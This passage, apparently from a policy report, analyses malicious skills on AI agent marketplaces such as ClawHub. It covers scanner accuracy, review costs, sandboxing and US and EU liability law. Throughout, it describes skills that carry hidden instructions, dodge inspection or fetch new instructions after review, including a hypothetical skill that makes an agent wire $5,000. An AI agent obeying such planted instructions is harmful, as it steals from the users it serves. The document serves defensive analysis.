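Two of the five skills came from one account and installed password-stealing malware on Macs. Their setup instructions followed the same pattern as more than 300 skills in the January campaign, yet ClawHub had passed one and given no verdict on the other. A third skill was built to avoid full inspection. The security company JFrog had described it publicly in March, but ClawHub failed to follow up the warning, and the skill was still available in mid-May. The remaining two, money-radar and letssendit, contained no conventional malware for a virus scanner to find.

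OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so we can't calculate a miss rate from these five.

On 1 June, OpenClaw announced a partnership with the chip company NVIDIA and conceded that agent skills' reputation for being insecure "is earned". NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, looks for hidden instructions and for code that doesn't match a skill's description. Each skill gets a Skill Card that shows who published it, what it can do and where it came from, based on ClawHub's own checks. An AI model uses the findings of SkillSpector, VirusTotal and ClawHub's fixed rules to label the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. A SkillSpector warning alone doesn't block a skill.

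ClawHub has since added a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent. It also rejects skills that contain a type of file this scanner can't read, according to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*. *Security Audits* warns users that a skill that passes may still be unsafe.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, reports results for 67,453 skills. At least one of the three scanners flagged 52.8% of the skills, but all three flagged only 0.69%. The AI model labelled 37.8% of the skills suspicious and 206 of them, or 0.3%, malicious. VirusTotal flagged 150 of those 206, and SkillSpector flagged only 14.

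No simple rule for combining the scanners would work well. A marketplace that blocked every skill flagged by any of them would lose more than half its catalogue. Blocking only skills that all three flagged would let through at least 192 of the 206. The figures can't show which scanner is most accurate, because the AI model had seen the scanners' findings before choosing its labels.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

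Suppose a scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. The table shows the scanner's results for 100,000 skills, first at the rate of malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues found on two community sites, then at the rate Koi found on ClawHub during the January campaign.

| | 0.16% malicious | 12% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 160 | 12,000 |
| Malicious skills caught | 152 | 11,400 |
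| Good skills wrongly flagged | 1,997 | 1,760 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 7% | 87% |

The scanner is equally good in both columns. At the lower rate, good skills are so much more common than bad ones that false alarms on just 2% of them far outnumber the 152 correct alarms. A scanner that looked excellent in early February 2026 could therefore produce mostly false alarms a few months later, even if neither the scanner nor the skills it flags had changed.

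At the lower rate, at least half the scanner's alarms would be right only if it wrongly flagged no more than about 0.15% of good skills. Few of the scanners researchers have tested come close to that limit.

### Error rates in published tests

The broadest comparison, *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026), ran six detectors on 886 malicious skills and 591 harmless ones. *MalSkillBench* (2026) used 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills, and *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) used 80 malicious and 60 harmless ones. The last column of the table applies each detector's error rates to a catalogue where 0.16% of skills are malicious.

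| Detector | Test | Malicious skills caught | Good skills wrongly flagged | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter, a community tool | Yang and colleagues | 93.0% | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | Yang and colleagues | 86.1% | 8.5% | 1.6% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner with an AI model | Yang and colleagues | 95.1% | 17.8% | 0.8% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector with an AI model | Yang and colleagues | 94.2% | 22.2% | 0.7% |
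| ClawHub's fixed rules | Yang and colleagues | 7.4% | 0% | No false alarms in the test |
| Sentry Skill Scanner | *MalSkillBench* | 98.4% | 23.4% | 0.7% |
| VirusTotal | *MalSkillBench* | 21.6% | 0.1% | 26% |
| Cisco's scanner, default settings | *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 91% | 55% | 0.3% |

Detectors that catch nearly all malicious skills also flag many good ones, while more cautious detectors miss most of the malicious skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) reports the same trade-off. VirusTotal did much better on the 703 malicious skills in *MalSkillBench* that came from real marketplaces, catching 87.9% of them. Antivirus companies may already have known about this malware from published reports, so the figure could overstate how well they would catch a new attack.

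False alarms may be rarer on ordinary skills than on the ones researchers choose for tests. But Yang and colleagues collected about 84,500 of SkillSpector's reports from ClawHub and found that it advised against installing 45.8% of the skills.

Over a third of the false-alarm findings that Yang and colleagues examined concerned access to passwords or other local data. One detector blocked a phone-call skill for sending an access key back to the service that had issued it, which is how such services normally identify a customer. Useful add-ons need much of the access that thieves want, so a scanner has to determine what the access is for.

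The misses are more encouraging because better instructions can prevent some of them. In about three-quarters of the cases where a detector using an AI model missed a malicious skill, it had noticed the dangerous content but rated it too mild or dismissed it. When the researchers rewrote skill-vetter's instructions, its overall accuracy score rose in eight of nine settings. Skill-vetter's false-alarm rate rose from about 6% to 31% when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 replaced the open model Qwen3.6, so operators need to retest a detector whenever they change its model.

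The results of *SkillProbe*, from March 2026, also depend on the model. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a team of AI agents that looks for malicious patterns, gaps between a skill's description and its code, and skills that could become dangerous when used together. Of the 2,500 most-downloaded skills on ClawHub, the system marked 30.4% as "conditional", meaning that somebody should review them. On a smaller set of 20 skills, that share ranged from 5% to 45% depending on which of eight models was used. Guo and colleagues had no set of skills already known to be safe or malicious, so the study gives no error rates. Their claim that over 90% of popular skills failed a rigorous audit counts as failures the 59.8% that passed with minor findings.

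*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, June 2026) describes a different design, which trades more misses for fewer false alarms. It uses attention, a measure of how strongly a language model draws on each part of a text. An instruction has to attract some attention for the agent to follow it, so a small model picks out the five passages that attract the most, and a larger model evaluates only those. In a test on 141 skills, the detector caught 11 of the 21 malicious ones and flagged none of the 120 good ones.

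The researchers then scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces, which cost about $34 with the larger model. Two researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills and agreed that 131 were malicious and 27 were false alarms. Another 80 were tools for attacking other systems, and the remaining 121 remained in dispute. The study's figure of 83% correct excludes the last two groups. Of all 359 flagged skills, 36% were confirmed malicious, which is still far better than the single-digit shares in the table.

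All these detectors mainly read a skill's files. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) compares that method with running skills in an isolated environment and recording what they do. Across 6,309 listings, reading the files raised 303 alarms about malicious intent and running the skills raised 44, but only 11 listings appeared in both groups. One short run uses only a small part of a skill's code, and a file check can miss behaviour that appears only when the skill runs. An operator that uses both methods will probably find more threats but will also have more alarms to check.

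To estimate what the scanner had missed, the researchers read 140 randomly chosen listings that it had cleared and found no threats. This means that likely no more than about 2.1% of the cleared listings were malicious. The result is weak evidence that the scanner works, because at the expected rate of 0.16%, a sample of 140 would usually contain no malicious skills even if the scanner had missed all of them. Metano Labs, which employs three of the five authors, built the scanner, and nobody outside the company evaluated it.

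### What human review costs

A human reviewer can make judgements that a virus scanner can't, such as whether money-radar's financial advice was honest. Identifying scam ads takes the same kind of judgement.

The cost of reviewing alarms depends on how many there are. Suppose each review takes half an hour and costs $25. Reviewing the imaginary scanner's 2,149 alarms per 100,000 skills would cost about $54,000, or $353 for each malicious skill found. If each of those skills would otherwise cost ten users $1,000 each, as in the earlier example of a free registry, review prevents about $28 of harm for every dollar spent.

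At skill-vetter's measured error rates, reviewers would have to check about 6,400 alarms. Review would then cost $1.61 per listed skill and prevent almost $15 of harm, assuming the reviewers make no mistakes. Society would still benefit overall, but an operator that pays for only 10% of the harm would lose money, because it would spend $1.61 per skill to save $1.49.

Koc and colleagues write that disputed skills on ClawHub often need human judgement. The AI model had labelled 25,504 skills suspicious, and reviewing them all at half an hour each would take one person about seven years of full-time work.

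Experts also disagree about what is malicious. The two reviewers in Etteib and colleagues' study had several years of security experience, yet a third of the flagged skills remained disputed. Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues had confirmed as malicious and agreed on only 95. Their stricter standard lowers the rate of malicious skills in the January 2026 catalogues from 0.16% to about 0.1%, and only 4% of the imaginary scanner's alarms would be correct.

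Some of the disagreement is about policy. ClawHub labelled one skill malicious because it helped agents get around websites' bot defences, although it did not attack the person who installed it. A TV remote control by a known OpenClaw maintainer was labelled suspicious because it didn't clearly disclose all the ways someone could send it commands.

A marketplace can act on an alarm before a reviewer checks it. If an alarm is right 7% of the time, its accuracy is well above the 1.5% threshold in the earlier example of an add-on that could do $10,000 of harm. That easily justifies a temporary hold, although it would be a poor reason to ban the author. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub lifts a hold when it confirms a false alarm, and lets authors download the scan results for a blocked version, correct the problem and submit a new one. A dishonest author can use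 the same results to learn what the scanners detected.

### Fixed versions and checks after a change

Malvertisers swapped files after approval. A marketplace can keep add-on authors from doing the same by storing the exact files it checked under a fixed version number. A digital signature also proves who released the files and that nobody has altered them since. ClawHub stores and checks each release separately, but signing was only a proposal when Koc and colleagues described the system in June.

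Neither measure would have stopped the email thief behind postmark-mcp, who put the malicious line in a properly numbered update. Stopping such an attack requires checking every update, which ClawHub's current rules provide for. Reviewers can save time by reading only what has changed, since a single added line was enough to steal email in the postmark-mcp case.

Rechecking also delays legitimate updates, including urgent security fixes. ClawHub's automated publishing process for plugins allows 30 minutes by default for a release to become public. Human review could take days, so an operator might release small corrections after automated checks and have a person review any update that requests new access or contacts a new address.

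Even after a marketplace approves a fixed version of a skill, that version can install different code later if it depends on outside software. Pandey and colleagues found that 2,871 of their 6,309 listings depended on outside software, and almost 99% of those did not fix the version of at least one outside component. In 75 listings, a component came from an address that an outsider might be able to take over.

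Operators also need to recheck old entries when they learn about a new attack. Unit 42 should not have had to rediscover the skill that JFrog had described in March. Cost is hardly an obstacle to rescanning a whole catalogue at the prices Etteib and colleagues paid.

### Declared permissions

With a permissions declaration, users can see what an add-on needs before it runs. Websites that sold ad slots, by contrast, seldom knew what an ad would do on their pages.

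The common skill format has a field where authors can list the tools a skill uses. Listing a tool lets the agent use it without asking the user, but leaving one out doesn't stop the skill from using it. Among the listings whose settings Pandey and colleagues could read, only 12.7% declared any tools, and 59% of those understated what the skill could do. Authors also can't use the field to declare access to passwords.

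Pandey and colleagues note that Android, browser extensions and voice assistants have the opposite problem. Those systems block whatever a developer hasn't requested, so developers tend to request too much. Enforcing permissions for skills would make declarations more complete but probably also longer, and users who see a long list every time may stop reading it.

Pandey and colleagues suggest that the marketplace or an independent assessor write the list instead, based on the skill's actual files. ClawHub's Skill Cards are a step in this direction.

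### Isolation and limits on outside content

Isolation is a safeguard against the malicious add-ons that get past every check. The agent developer runs the add-on in a closed environment with only the files, accounts and network connections that its task requires. Most large websites failed to put an equivalent sandbox around their ads.

A calculator doesn't need the internet or the user's saved passwords, so isolation would have made the calculator skill with the reverse shell nearly harmless. Isolation could also have stopped a stock-analysis skill that Etteib and colleagues found, which sent every request through a server the attacker chose. The agent could have blocked connections to every address except the market-data service.

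An email skill is harder to contain because it needs permission to read and send the user's messages. A hidden copy sent to the attacker looks much like any other email. An agent can ask the user to approve each new recipient, but that makes it somewhat less convenient to use.

Some skills fetch new instructions after review, as in AIR's test and in money-radar. Ads that changed after approval exploited the same gap. A marketplace could address this by limiting outside content. It could require all instructions and programs to be in the package it checked, and let the add-on fetch only data, such as prices or weather reports.

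The rule is easy to apply to programs but hard to apply to text, because a model may treat a sentence in a weather report as an instruction. It would also affect honest authors. Yang and colleagues found that about 9% of false alarms involved installing software or other outside code, including one program's official installation command. An operator could allow such downloads from a list of known sources if the author specifies a fixed version. Unit 42 recommends that organisations also monitor what their agents connect to and compare it with the add-on's documentation.

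### Review in older stores

Stores for voice assistants and browser extensions faced these choices earlier. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that found weak vetting and incomplete disclosure of permissions. After Amazon approved a skill, its developers could still change how it worked from their own servers. In browser stores, many extensions that broke the rules resembled ones the stores had already examined, and the rule-breaking extensions often stayed available after researchers found them.

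These findings show that a single check before listing leaves the same gap in a software store as it did in advertising. Review may still be useful, since the findings leave out the bad entries that reviewers rejected or that attackers decided not to submit. Comparing new entries with known bad ones could catch many copied extensions, as it could have caught the 85 near-identical skills from one author.

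A phone's operating system keeps each app's data separate and makes the app ask for access to things such as the camera, so a malicious app that passes review can usually do only limited damage. Many skills lack these restrictions, and a skill on a desktop computer may have access to everything the agent can reach. Copying an app store's review process without the restrictions would therefore give users less protection than they have on their phones.

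### Deposits, delayed payouts and hobbyists

A marketplace can also make attacks less profitable by asking authors for a deposit and returning it after several months without a confirmed violation. If a thief expects to make $600 from a malicious skill, and the marketplace catches 90% of such skills before it returns the deposit, the deposit would have to exceed $667 for the thief to expect a loss.

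Few hobbyists would put up $667 to share a free tool. A deposit of $10 per skill would be easier to afford and would still discourage mass uploads, since the account behind 354 skills in the ClawHub campaign would have needed $3,540. The marketplace could waive the deposit for an author's first three add-ons, which would cover the typical author in Pandey and colleagues' sample, who had only one. The waiver would work only with a reasonable identity check, because an attacker could otherwise spread uploads over many accounts. The operator should never keep a deposit because of a scanner's alarm alone, since most alarms may be wrong.

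Delayed payment works in a similar way for authors who sell their add-ons. Benjamin Edelman, an economist who studies online advertising, has proposed that advertisers pay small ad partners in arrears, which gives the advertisers time to discover fraud and withhold the money. If an author sells $1,000 worth of a useless add-on each month and complaints take two months to arrive, a marketplace that pays after 90 days still holds all the money when it learns of the problem, while one that pays after 30 days has already paid out some of it.

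Delaying payouts does nothing against a skill that steals passwords, because the thief's income never passes through the marketplace. Sellers paid money-radar's author directly, so a delay would not have affected that author either. Delayed payouts are therefore most useful against worthless paid add-ons. A high commission also gives an operator reason to tolerate add-ons of this kind. Honest authors have to wait for their money too, which is harder for a student than for a software company.

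Operators can spare hobbyists much of this burden by matching the checks to what an add-on can do. About half the listings that Pandey and colleagues examined scored zero on their exposure scale, mostly because they were plain guidance or reference material. Another 628, or 10%, could read private data, take in untrusted content and send information out, a combination that makes data theft possible. The researchers consider that group small enough to review by hand. But the same share of a catalogue of 1.24 million skills would be more than 120,000.

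## Liability rules for agent marketplaces

Suppose a user gives her agent her bank login and installs a free budgeting skill from a marketplace. The skill contains an instruction to send $5,000 to a stranger, and the agent follows it. The skill's author used a false name and has disappeared.

The bank may refuse to refund her. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase executives said in October that customers could be liable if an agent using their login took an unwanted action. That leaves three companies she might sue. The table shows her best claim against each in December 2026, though none is strong.

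| Defendant | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace operator | Misleading statements about the marketplace's safety | Fault or contract under national law, usually only if the operator knew about the skill |
| Agent developer | Careless design, such as letting the agent send money without asking | Fault or contract under national law |
| Model provider | Careless design, if it also built the agent | Fault or contract under national law |

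### Section 230 and app stores

In the closest American precedent, Hadona Diep and Ryumei Nagao say that Toast Plus, an app they downloaded from Apple's App Store, was a fake designed to steal cryptocurrency. *Ninth Circuit Does More Ninth Circuit Things in its Latest Section 230* (Goldman, 2024) gives their losses as $5,000 and $500,000.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Diep v. Apple, Inc.* (2024), Section 230 blocked the plaintiffs' claims for negligence, hacking and wiretapping, because each depended on Apple's decision to approve an app or its failure to remove it. Two claims under state privacy laws also failed. Those laws require companies to protect personal information with reasonable security, but the plaintiffs had not described any failure separate from Apple's role in monitoring apps. The decision is not binding precedent, but it applies the usual Section 230 test, and an operator sued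 over a listed skill would cite it.

But the court held that Section 230 did not protect Apple's own statements about the safety of its store, and that Apple could not use its terms of service to escape liability for misleading customers. The plaintiffs still had to explain why the statements would mislead a reasonable customer and show that they had relied on them, and the court gave them another chance to do so.

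The budgeting skill's victim would therefore need to find a promise that the marketplace operator had made. ClawHub warns that a skill that passes its checks may still be unsafe, so she would have little basis for a claim against it. OpenAI describes its review process to authors, so she might have a claim if the company did less than it described and she had relied on that description. As with Meta's terms in *Calise*, operators that promise little face less liability.

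An operator that handles payments may have less protection under Section 230. Pakistan Today's *Apple, Google, Meta must face lawsuits over casino-style gambling apps* describes Judge Edward Davila's refusal to apply Section 230 to claims that the companies had improperly processed payments for the apps. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit that supports the plaintiffs, the companies argue that payment processing is a neutral tool because they offer it to every app. The appeal was before the Ninth Circuit in July, according to EPIC's *Section 230 Does Not Immunize App Stores for Selling Illegal Casino Chips* (2026). A ruling for the plaintiffs would matter for paid add-ons but not for free skills.

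### Recommendations and the agent's own acts

The marketplace may also have recommended the skill. Courts in the Ninth Circuit usually treat a recommendation algorithm as a neutral tool, so the operator would probably keep its immunity even if it ranked the skill first. But in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech. The case concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended a video of a choking challenge.

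An assistant might also write the recommendation itself, for example by telling the user that the skill is a safe way to track her spending. Under Judge Seeborg's reasoning in *Bouck*, Section 230 would not cover that sentence because nobody else provided it.

A bank transfer is even harder to describe as publishing. The agent developer could argue that the harm came from the skill's text, which somebody else wrote. But the user could reply that the developer should have made the agent ask before paying a new recipient, a change that didn't require removing or editing any skill. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Parents whose sons had died in a car crash blamed a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, and the court let them sue because Snap could have changed the filter without policing anyone's messages.

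The user would then have trouble recovering purely financial losses. American courts generally don't allow product liability claims for such losses, and they restrict negligence claims too. The agent developer's terms probably limit what she could recover for breach of contract.

The model provider has the same defences. If a different company built the agent, the provider can also argue that it supplied only a component and that the agent developer chose what the agent could do without asking permission. OpenAI could not make this argument about ChatGPT, because it built both the agent and the model and also runs the directory.

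### When a marketplace counts as the seller

The user would have a better case if the skill had injured her, for example by making the agent override a heater's safety limit. She could then argue, as several Amazon customers have, that the marketplace had sold her a defective product.

Heather Oberdorf bought a dog collar from a third-party seller on Amazon. The collar broke, and the leash sprang back and blinded her in one eye. Neither she nor Amazon could find the seller. In 2019 a Third Circuit panel held 2–1 that Amazon counted as a seller under Pennsylvania law, reasoning that it might be the only company an injured customer could pursue and that it could remove dangerous products. The panel also held that Section 230 protected Amazon from claims that it should have added warnings to the listing, but not from claims about the sale. The full court set the decision aside and referred the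 question to Pennsylvania's supreme court, but the parties settled before it answered. *Oberdorf* is not a precedent, but it is the closest match to the budgeting skill because the seller could not be found.

California courts have gone further. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a laptop battery from a third-party seller exploded, and the court held that Amazon could be strictly liable because it was heavily involved in the sale. Amazon had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped the package. A year later, in *Loomis v. Amazon*, the court extended this reasoning because Amazon had been "instrumental in the sale", according to the law firm Buchalter (2026). The Texas Supreme Court disagreed in 2021, holding that Amazon was not a seller because it had never owned the product.

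Under the California approach, AWS Marketplace looks fairly similar to a seller because it takes the customer's payment and keeps a commission. The MCP Registry does not, since it only lists where to find tool servers. ClawHub falls between them because it stores and delivers skills but takes no money. A court would also have to accept that a skill is a product, whereas nobody doubted that the collar and the battery were products.

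Congress could settle part of the liability question. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs or missing warnings. It would help users more in lawsuits against agent developers or model providers than against marketplace operators that list other people's work. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

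### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still governs older products, so an add-on's listing date could decide a case.

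A directive does not by itself let one private party sue another, so national parliaments must pass laws to put it into effect. The deadline is 9 December. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by about August, and five countries, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's government had not yet sent parliament a bill by 4 December, which Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) calls lagging behind. Courts in late countries must interpret their existing law in line with the directive where they can, but that may not be enough for a victim.

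The directive would not compensate the budgeting skill's victim in any country, because it covers injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the list omits lost money, even though a company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer. Most of the harm in the ClawHub campaign would also not be covered, because copying a password does not destroy or corrupt it.

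Suppose the skill had destroyed her family photos instead. The directive covers this damage but would not cover a freelancer's client files, because it excludes data used for professional purposes. Whether anyone has to pay her also depends on several other points.

The EU directive does not settle whether a skill made of English sentences is software. Its recitals, or introductory notes, treat software as a product even when it runs remotely, but they exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, and "the mere source code of software". The author of such a skill could argue that it is only information. It is probably better seen as software, since its purpose is to make a machine do something.

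**Is the agent developer responsible for add-ons?** A manufacturer is liable for a defective component if it authorised or consented to the component's connection to its product. OpenAI may meet this condition because it approves each plugin. According to the recitals, a company does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible. As in Prodigy, a developer whose agent accepts any skill from anywhere could therefore face less liability for add-ons than one with a strict directory. The victim could still argue that the open agent was itself defective because it obeyed a stranger's instructions.

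The directive exempts free and open-source software if its author develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. That protects a hobbyist who shares a calculator skill, and perhaps volunteers who maintain a free agent. IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. A company that builds a free component into its own commercial product remains liable for that product.

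Under the platform rule, if no responsible company in the EU can be found, the victim can ask the marketplace to name one or to name whoever supplied it with the product. The marketplace becomes liable if it fails to answer within a month. But the rule covers only platforms where consumers can buy from businesses, and only if an average consumer would think that the platform, or someone under its control, supplied the product. ClawHub shows each author's name, and many of its authors are not businesses, so the rule would rarely apply to it.

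An operator that delivers the add-on itself might also count as a distributor, and distributors have the same one-month duty regardless of what consumers believe. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms that a platform can be liable like any other company in the supply chain. Supplying a product free of charge is enough if done in the course of a commercial activity. A marketplace that verifies its authors can answer a victim's request more easily, so both rules give operators a reason to check identities.

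The directive also makes cases easier to prove. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A similar rule for scam ads might have revealed Meta's 95% threshold without a leak. The directive also prevents companies from using their terms of service to exclude liability.

Victims with financial losses have to rely on national law. The European Commission proposed separate rules on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October 2026, while centre-right members argued that the AI Act was enough.

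### Security duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices, and it applies in every member state without the need for national laws. Manufacturers have had to report exploited security flaws and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). Under the text adopted in 2024, the main duties, such as designing products securely and fixing flaws, apply from 11 December 2027.

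People who publish skills to steal from users will not report them, so the reporting duty matters mostly for agent developers whose products attackers have exploited. The Act exempts free open-source software outside commercial activity and places lighter duties on organisations that support open-source projects meant for commercial use. The OpenClaw Foundation might be one of these organisations.

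The Act does not give victims a right to compensation, but it can help them win compensation under the Product Liability Directive. Courts applying the Directive presume that a product was defective if it violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage that occurred.

### Why the author's liability is not enough

Liability does not deter an author whom nobody can find, or one who has no money to pay.

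Shavell showed in 1986 that liability can give people and firms too little reason to prevent harm they couldn't fully pay for. The same applies to marketplace operators. Suppose an operator has a 10% chance of listing a skill that does $10 million of harm, and better vetting would halve that chance for $300,000. Vetting would prevent $500,000 of harm on average, so it is worth the cost to society. But an operator with $4 million in assets can't lose more than that, so vetting would save it only $200,000 on average, less than the vetting costs.

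Under strict liability, vetting would cut this operator's expected payments from $400,000 to $200,000, saving less than the $300,000 that vetting costs. Under negligence, an operator that vets properly owes nothing, so vetting would save it the full $400,000 and be worth the cost. Negligence therefore gives an operator a financial reason to vet if it has more than $3 million in assets, while strict liability does so only above $6 million. Neither rule gives that reason to a volunteer registry with almost no assets.

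The result assumes that courts know how much vetting is appropriate and can tell whether the operator did it. It also assumes that the operator understands the risk. ClawHub's operator may not have understood it in January 2026, although OpenSourceMalware's reports soon made it clear.

In Hua and Spier's model, a platform liable for harm that firms cannot cover has reason to raise the price of access and look for harmful firms. The best level of liability depends on whether users must consent to each interaction, how much of the harm users take into account, and whether others can observe the platform's effort.

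An agent marketplace with a free catalogue has no access price to raise, so only the second incentive remains. Users are also less able to protect themselves when an agent chooses a tool without asking them. This makes the case for operator liability stronger than it is for a classified-ads site, where buyers can inspect a used bicycle before paying.

### How large a share should the operator pay?

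In the earlier advertising example (R = $100, H = $1,000 and B = $150), society's threshold for removal is a 13% chance of fraud, and the platform's is 100/(1,000s), where s is the liability share. The two thresholds match when s is about 77%.

A platform that paid for all the harm would set its threshold at 10%. It would then remove advertisers whose chance of fraud was between 10% and 13%, although society would be better off keeping them. The platform compares the harm with its own $100 and ignores the other $50 that an honest advertiser creates.

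With R, H and B as before, the general formula for the matching share is

s = R(B + H)/(BH).

When the possible harm is very large, this share is close to R/B, the fraction of an honest listing's value that the operator receives. An operator that earns $3 from an add-on worth $150 would need only about a 2% share of liability to set the right removal threshold. For a free registry that gains nothing from a listing, the right share is zero, because any liability would lead it to remove add-ons at the slightest suspicion.

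The right share of liability is higher for checking skills than for deleting them. In the earlier example of a free registry, an unchecked skill causes $16 of expected harm, and the operator will spend that much on a check only if it is liable for all of the harm. A share low enough to keep a free registry from deleting too many skills therefore leads to too little checking. The law can avoid this conflict by setting requirements for the checks themselves, or by making operators give honest authors a quick second review.

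The table applies both examples to five possible rules.

| Rule | Chance of fraud above which the operator removes | Most it would spend to check a skill |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for all harm | 10% | $16 |
| Negligence, if courts enforce society's threshold | 13% | Enough to meet the court's standard |
| Notice-based liability for all harm after a complaint | Never before a complaint, 10% after | Nothing before a complaint |
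| Safe harbour earned by vetting | Set by the conditions | Enough to meet the conditions |
| Reimbursement of half of each loss | 20% | $8 |

### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, ad companies would have had less to gain from blaming one another. The revised EU directive lets a victim claim the whole loss from any one liable company, which can then seek contributions from the others. The companies must then work out among themselves who failed, and they have the contracts and records to do so.

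The drawback is that operators may remove legitimate skills. An operator that earned nothing from listings and paid for every theft would be tempted to block every skill a scanner flagged, and hobbyists with few users would have little chance of getting the decision reversed. A volunteer registry might close, or stop storing files and only publish links to them.

Spier and Van Loo (2025) conclude that the economic case for platform immunity is unsound, partly because many wrongdoers cannot pay and many victims are not the platform's users. Judges and lawmakers have often worried that liability would make platforms cut services or go out of business. Spier and Van Loo's conclusion is convincing for AWS or OpenAI, which can pass on the cost of liability in their prices, but less so for a registry that charges nothing.

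A negligence rule would let a careful registry survive. In advertising, the rule was weak because nobody had defined reasonable care, and Section 230 let courts dismiss cases without defining it. Care should be easier to define for agent marketplaces because researchers have already measured some of the possible precautions. In the earlier example, which used skill-vetter's error rates, scanning with human review cost $1.61 per skill and prevented almost $15 of harm. American courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, so a well-funded operator that skipped scanning and review would look careless.

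The first campaign on ClawHub would have been an easy case, since one account uploaded 354 skills within days. Money-radar would be a hard case, because experts could reasonably disagree about whether its biased advice was malicious. Courts also judge precautions after the harm, when the warning signs look more obvious than they did beforehand.

*Platform Liability Rules* (Hua and Spier, 2023) finds that strict liability and negligence can both motivate a platform to take proper precautions. It also notes that attracting more users brings in more revenue but increases the harm. Under negligence, a careful platform does not pay for the harm that remains, so it has less reason to limit its growth than under strict liability. This is a disadvantage of negligence for a catalogue that grows as fast as ClawHub did.

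### Waiting for a complaint

A volunteer registry can comply with notice-based liability more easily than with any of the alternatives, because it only has to read complaints and act on them. The rule would also have covered some of the worst failures on ClawHub. With a short deadline, such as two days after a detailed report from a security company, the skill that JFrog described would have come down about two months sooner.

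As with infected ads, though, complaints come too late to protect the first victims, and the early users of the copied skills on skills.sh had nothing to report. Scam ads also remain common in Europe, where platforms have faced a similar rule for years.

Complaints can be false. If a free registry became fully liable after any complaint, it would gain nothing by defending an honest author, so a competitor could get a popular skill removed with an email. Requiring evidence would help, and so would suspending a skill, instead of deleting it, until someone has reviewed the complaint.

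### A safe harbour earned by vetting

A safe harbour for operators that carry out specified checks gives small operators more certainty about their liability than a negligence standard does. It also rewards vetting, which the *Prodigy* ruling penalised. Britain's draft code on fraudulent ads takes this approach.

Operators could meet the conditions for immunity without stopping the attacks. If the only condition were a virus scan, an operator could qualify by using VirusTotal, which missed nearly four-fifths of the malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*. Once immune, it would have no financial reason to do more.

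Better conditions would require operators, after listing an add-on, to check every update, rescan it when a new attack becomes known, and act on reports by a deadline. The law should also withhold protection from an operator that keeps an add-on it believes to be malicious. Otherwise a marketplace could rate a skill 90% likely to be malicious, as Meta's system did with advertisers, and keep it listed without liability.

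Vetting requirements can favour large companies. If a compliance programme costs $500,000 a year, that is 50 cents per user for a marketplace with a million users and $50 per user for one with 10,000. *The Economics of Platform Liability* (Lefouili and Madio, 2022) surveys such side effects, including changes in prices, business models and competition between platforms. The operator of an agent marketplace might, for instance, charge add-on developers, or stop storing add-ons so that it no longer resembled a seller. Because the article weighs many possible effects without combining them in a single model, it does not predict which would dominate among agent marketplaces.

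Exempting small companies would ease their burden but repeat a mistake from advertising, where many of the networks with the most malicious ads were small. A threshold based on installs would fit the risk better than one based on revenue, since ClawHub earned nothing from listings when attackers filled it with malware. This would work only if attackers can't fake the install counts. Several small catalogues could also share one scanning service to spread the fixed cost.

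### Reimbursement and compulsory insurance

None of the other rules guarantees that the budgeting skill's victim will get her $5,000 back. A reimbursement rule would make the operator refund her, up to a fixed limit, without a lawsuit. The operator would then try to recover the money from the skill's author. Compulsory insurance would ensure that she could be paid even if the operator had few assets. Card payments already work partly this way.

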